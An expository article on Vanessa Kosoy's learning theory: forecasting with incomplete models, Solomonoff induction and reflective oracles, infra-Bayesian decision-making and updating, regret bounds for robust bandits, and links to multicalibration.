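The structure of the proof comes from logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues built their algorithm from a routine that sets prices a single trader cannot beat, a second that keeps traders within a budget, and a third that merges infinitely many traders into one. Kosoy has a counterpart for each, and lists what she changed:

- Her forecaster predicts a sequence of observations, where a logical inductor prices sentences of formal logic.
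- Each of her forecasts is a probability measure over infinite sequences, while a logical inductor prices finitely many sentences at a time. Expected values therefore need no separate treatment.
- Her observations may be random. A deductive process publishes a fixed series of theorems.

Her gamblers also don't have to be computationally efficient. They can follow any countable collection of betting rules regular enough for probability theory to handle, whereas the logical induction criterion covers only polynomial-time traders.

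Kosoy credits *Defensive Forecasting* with similar ideas in a simpler setting, where each forecast is one probability for one bit. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Takemura proved in 2004 that a forecaster can also make forecasts that a gambler can't win against when the outcomes form any compact metric space. Infinite sequences of bits form such a space, so Takemura's lemma already supplies the kind of forecasts Kosoy needs. Her main addition is the link to incomplete models. She constructs gamblers whose bets enforce these models, and proves that forecasts converge if they dominate these gamblers.

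### A limit without a timetable

Theorem 1 holds only in the limit and gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to work out how many observations it takes for the forecasts to reflect the copying rule. Kosoy also does not analyze computation. The fixed-point and selection theorems prove that suitable forecasts exist but give no procedure for computing them.

The theorem allows the true process to be arbitrarily complex, but it sets no limit on the forecaster's complexity. It therefore doesn't show that a forecaster of any particular complexity can do the predicting, and only partly supports MIRI's description of the approach as letting an agent make predictions about environments as complex as itself, or more so. The theorem also covers only prediction, not how an agent should choose its actions.

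### Solomonoff induction and the repeated bit

The repeated-bit rule was a known test for *Solomonoff induction*, an older method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It is Bayesian forecasting with every computable hypothesis, including every computable combination of rules, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It learns the true measure whenever that measure is computable. The difficulty arises when the unrestricted bits follow no computable pattern, because then none of the hypotheses is true.

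Marcus Hutter asked whether the method would still learn to predict the repeated bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane answered the question six years later, in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They point out that similar problems arise in practice. For example, a program that learns to read handwriting receives images and labels in turn. A simple rule may determine the label for each image, but there is no reason to expect a simple or even computable rule for which image comes next.

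They show that the ordinary version of Solomonoff induction can fail. They construct a sequence that always obeys the rule, using the method's own predictions to choose the free bits. At infinitely many of the repeated bits, the probability of the correct value is below 1 by at least a fixed amount. This happens because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. If both are divided by their sum at each step, the probability of the correct repeated bit tends to 1, and the same holds for any computable rule that predicts some of the bits and is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether this extends to rules that give probabilities, such as "every second bit is a 1 with probability 0.7".

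### A bound on the number of errors

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers that question for a modified predictor and gives the kind of bound that Kosoy's theorem lacks. A *reflective oracle* is an idealized device that answers questions about randomized programs, including programs that use the same oracle. If a program always halts, the oracle correctly reports whether its probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold, except that it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. Allowing random answers avoids a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. With such an oracle, the Solomonoff mixture is a proper probability measure, and the hypotheses in the mixture can use the mixture itself.

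Kusum considers incomplete models that give a lower and an upper bound for the probability that the next bit is a 1. The bounds may depend on the history, but they must be computable. For the repeated-bit rule, both bounds equal the previous bit at every second position, and elsewhere they are 0 and 1. If the true process respects the bounds, then

2E[Σd²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

At each step, d is the distance from the predicted probability of a 1 to the allowed interval. If the interval is 0.6 to 0.8, a prediction of 0.5 has d = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.7 has d = 0. The sum Σ runs over infinitely many steps, and E is the average over the sequences that the true process might produce. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the two bounds. C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the program encoding, but not on the model. The factor ln 2 converts K from bits to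 the natural-log units used in the proof.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. Whenever a prediction falls outside the allowed interval, the copy moves it to the nearest end. The copy is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, because a program with access to the oracle can compute it. The mixture therefore gives every finite sequence at least 2^−(K+C) times the probability that the copy gives it, so the copy's total advantage in log-probability is at most (K + C) ln 2. Each correction of size d adds at least 2d² to the expected advantage, so the squares of the corrections must have a finite expected sum.

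The bound also implies that the predictor's expected number of steps with an error above ε is at most (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²). If K + C = 100, the limit is about 3,466 steps for ε = 0.1 and about 13,863 for ε = 0.05. Simpler rules have a smaller K and so a lower limit. The bound does not restrict when the errors occur, so a late one is always possible.

Kusum extends the result to events that depend on the next m bits, for any fixed m, with a bound somewhat more than m times as large. Kosoy's theorem is still much more general, since it covers arbitrary convex sets of measures and many more kinds of observation. Kusum proves her theorem only for sequences of bits, though she says her results extend to any finite set of symbols. The question about probabilistic rules is also still open for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, which has no oracle.

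The oracle is a strong assumption too. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which means an algorithm can approximate their answers more and more closely, but there is no general way to compute how close it has come. Kusum therefore bounds the number of errors without giving a practical way to compute the predictions.

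## What later work took from the papers, including infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's 2017 forecaster learns true regularities of a world it cannot fully model, but does not have to act on them. Infra-Bayesianism, her later theory with Alexander Appel, also covers action. According to their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel, who posts as Diffractor, first wanted to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short post. The details "didn't really work", and Kosoy then found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases. The new series replaced all the earlier posts. Its introduction cites the 2017 paper as a general version of logical induction with lessons for acting in an unknown environment.

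Infra-Bayesianism kept the central idea of the 2017 paper, that a hypothesis is a convex set of measures and the learner needs only one of its hypotheses to be true. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why she doesn't replace the set with an average of its members. Any average that a reasoner can compute makes definite predictions about whatever the set leaves open, so using it means assuming that the whole world is simple enough to compute.

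The 2017 models constrain a sequence of observations. The main change in infra-Bayesianism is that the world responds to the agent's actions, so a hypothesis constrains what may follow each action. Kosoy took the sets of probabilities from *imprecise probability*, a field already used in mathematical economics, although she told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of it when she had the idea. She considers the main novelty to be the link with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

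### Planning for the worst case

A set of probabilities does not by itself determine what to do. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 8 at a 0.2 chance of rain and 4 at a 0.6 chance.

Infra-Bayesianism uses the *maximin* rule, which selects the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. Taking the umbrella guarantees an expected utility of 5 and going without guarantees only 4, so the agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 0.4, would value going without at 6 and leave the umbrella at home.

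People often choose in this cautious way. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), uses the Ellsberg paradox as an example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because a Bayesian's values for "red" and "black" must add up to $100 for each urn. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the maximin rule values a bet on either colour from that urn at $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

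The rule also gives a new reason for using convex sets. In the 2017 paper, convexity guaranteed that a single bet could make money under every measure in the model. Under this rule, making a set convex doesn't affect which action is chosen, because adding mixtures to the set never changes the worst case of any action.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

The 2017 paper updates an incomplete model by conditioning each of its measures separately on what has happened. This works for a forecaster, but it can make a worst-case planner abandon its own plan. Appel and Kosoy demonstrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probability for either:

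- In COPY, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if not.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. What it should say after heads depends on the expected reward of the whole plan:

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
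|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Without randomizing, the best plan is therefore to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If saying "heads" after heads earned 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS, the agent would break its plan, because after the separate update "heads" would have a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" a worst case of 0. Saying "tails" every time would still be the best plan, with a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3.

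The separate update goes wrong because it discards what the agent stood to earn if the coin had landed tails. That amount differs between the environments: it contributes 0.5 to the plan's value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps it as a constant. It also keeps the prior probability of the observation, here 0.5, as a weight on whatever happens next. After heads, the value of an answer in each environment is

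0.5 × (reward for the answer) + (expected reward from the tails branch).

For "heads" this gives 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and for "tails" it gives 0.5 and 0.75. These match the numbers in the table, so the agent sticks to its plan.

In the full theory of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of pairs, each containing a measure that need not add up to 1 and a constant. A Bayesian can drop the constant because adding the same amount to every option leaves their ranking unchanged. When an agent considers the worst case over several environments, the constants differ between environments and can change which one is worst. Unlike Bayes' rule, the update therefore depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the other branches, as Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP.

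### Worlds that predict the agent

Kosoy and Appel also used the worst-case rule to handle decision problems in which something predicts what the agent will do. In *Newcomb's problem*, a reliable predictor offers the agent two boxes, and the agent may take the first box alone or both. The second box contains $1,000, and the first contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone.

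For Newcomb's problem, Appel and Kosoy use a hypothesis in which the predictor may predict anything, but the agent gets an infinite reward if the prediction is false. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be right. Taking one box guarantees $1 million and taking both guarantees $1,000, so it takes one. The agent never observes anything that contradicts the hypothesis, because the predictor never errs. Kosoy first considered the infinite reward an ad hoc device, but later found that an empty set of probabilities, which represents an impossible event, has the same effect.

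The method can fail when the agent's reward depends on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. For example, in one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the contents of the boxes before choosing, and the predictor fills the first box only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes never sees a full first box, so that prediction is never tested. Kosoy says that adding a little randomness to the agent's actions solves the problem, but she finds this somewhat "hacky".

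### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

If it really rains on only 20% of days, the agent with the umbrella gives up an average of 3 a day. An agent that always plans for the worst case could lose a great deal in a mostly harmless world.

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and can average across hypotheses in the usual Bayesian way, as Kosoy explained on AXRP. Suppose it gives equal weight to "rain has a chance of 0.2 to 0.6" and "rain has a chance of 0.1 to 0.2". Going without an umbrella guarantees an expected payoff of at least 4 under the first hypothesis and 8 under the second. These average 6, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as separating uncertainty that an agent can average over from ambiguity that it should not average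 over.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) answer more of the objection in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, though they don't present their point as a reply. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent that learns well under all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If it rains on 20% of days and the agent's hypotheses include "0.1 to 0.2", it will eventually earn about 8 a day.

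The objection still applies when no hypothesis on the list describes what makes the world favourable. An agent whose only hypothesis is "0.2 to 0.6" may carry its umbrella for ever. In her thesis, Kosoy accepts a weaker standard of success in order to assume less about the world.

### Learning to act

That standard is a form of *regret*, which compares a learner with someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start:

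regret = T × V − (expected total reward over T rounds).

V is the highest average reward that such a person could guarantee. The learner must keep its regret low even if an adversary picks the outcome probabilities each round, within the limits of the true hypothesis. Measuring regret against the best action in hindsight would be more demanding, but Appel and Kosoy cite problems in which that regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

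Kosoy's thesis proves a regret bound for *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result of each choice. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting times. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The standard methods she considers assume either that each setting has a fixed distribution of results or that the reward varies regularly with the setting. Her method requires only that the set of possible distributions vary regularly with the setting.

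Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the results so far. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results are informative enough to narrow the set. It is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within that hypothesis. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The theorem requires hypotheses that fix certain averages through linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average a constant". A range such as "0.2 to 0.6" does not directly qualify, and Kosoy found that simple hypotheses that only set a bound on the expected reward often lead to high regret.

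### A betting market with error bounds

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper covers a wider class of hypotheses and again uses a betting market. It is the clearest case of direct influence, because Appel and Kosoy say that *Defensive Forecasting*, logical induction and Kosoy's 2017 paper inspired their method of estimation.

Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction lies outside it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept winning would eventually have more than this total, which is impossible, so the market's predictions must come close to every true hypothesis.

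Unlike the 2017 theorem, this argument gives a numerical bound. With N hypotheses and finitely many possible observations, the squared errors add up to at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is the distance from the market's prediction to the true hypothesis, averaged over the actions the learner might take. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, the total is at most about 12.2, however many rounds there are, so the squared error can exceed 0.01 in at most 1,220 rounds.

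A learner that chooses actions also needs a new kind of bettor. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an arm's reward at 0.7 or more. If the arm always gives 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner will overrate the arm. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market's reward prediction is too high.

They combine this market with a rule for choosing actions that either earn high reward or help tell the hypotheses apart. For problems in which the learner moves through a series of states, regret now grows as √T instead of T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, that means a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000, before constants that depend on the size of the problem. The learner chooses its policy for a whole episode in advance, so plain convex sets are enough and the special update rule isn't needed. But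 the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) returns to pure prediction and drops probabilities. Each hypothesis specifies which labels are allowed in each situation, much as the syntax of a programming language limits which symbol can come next. The learner also answers with a set of labels. Its answer is correct if it includes the label that occurs and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Over N rounds, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee stays bounded, grows roughly as √N or grows in proportion to N, depending on the hypotheses. If there are finitely many hypotheses, this limit is at most one less than their number.

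### Learning in polynomial time

The 2024 and 2025 bounds limit how much experience a learner needs, but not how much computation time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time learner whose regret is still about √T over T rounds. Their result covers a special case in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, and unknown linear equations relate the chosen arm to the average outcome.

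A simpler version of their algorithm shows where such bounds come from. The learner plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which leaves random noise of about 1/√n in the average. The learner also keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has learned to expect.

1. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The block may have cost up to about n in regret, but this happens only about log n times because each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor.
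2. If the average falls inside, the learner's estimate was nearly right, and it lost at most about 1/√n per round.

Ignoring logarithms, the total regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when the block length n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret on the order of 10,000.

The improved version ends a block as soon as the average is surprising enough, instead of waiting for the block to finish. Each block then adds about λ to the total and each round adds another 1/λ, where the designer chooses λ. The total is about λ + T/λ, again ignoring logarithms, and choosing λ = √T makes this about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. No learner can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improved version to the AI model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

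Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP. For example, replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite set, makes finding the best arm hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

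### What became of the estimators

The later work has much weaker links to the 2016 estimators paper. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper cites the forecasting paper but not the estimators paper. Kosoy and Pathak are also concerned with polynomial time, but their algorithm doesn't use optimal estimators. In its summary of Kosoy's research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) highlights a proposal for making an AI learn its user's values, which builds on a branch of infra-Bayesianism.

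Kosoy returned to logical uncertainty, the subject of the estimators. On the AXRP podcast, she said that reasoning about a world too complicated to describe exactly is "in some sense the problem of logical uncertainty" in another form, because both difficulties come from the reasoner's limits. She also described an infra-Bayesian agent that can run programs on a computer and treats that computer as part of its environment. The agent would learn mathematical facts from experience, as it learns anything else.

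However, the two theories represent ignorance differently. The optimal estimate for a hard-core bit is 1/2. An incomplete model that doesn't constrain the bit allows every probability from 0 to 1, and an agent using it plans for the worst of them.

The closest mathematical relatives of the estimators come from research on fairness in prediction. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and co-authors defined *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group that a given class of algorithms can pick out. *Outcome indistinguishability*, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2021, requires that no test in a given class can tell real outcomes from coin tosses with the predicted probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with answer f and prediction P, suppose a test outputs A₁ when it sees a "yes" and A₀ when it sees a "no". The difference between its average output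 on real and on simulated outcomes is

E[(f − P)(A₁ − A₀)].

Apart from the sign, this is what Kosoy's adversary wins by staking A₁ − A₀, so both theories require the same kind of quantity to be close to zero. This resemblance does not show that one line of work influenced the other. Work on multicalibration fixes a class of tests and lets the predictor be more complex than any of them, whereas Kosoy holds the estimator and its adversaries to the same polynomial limit. Sharing this limit makes it harder to prove that a suitable estimator exists.
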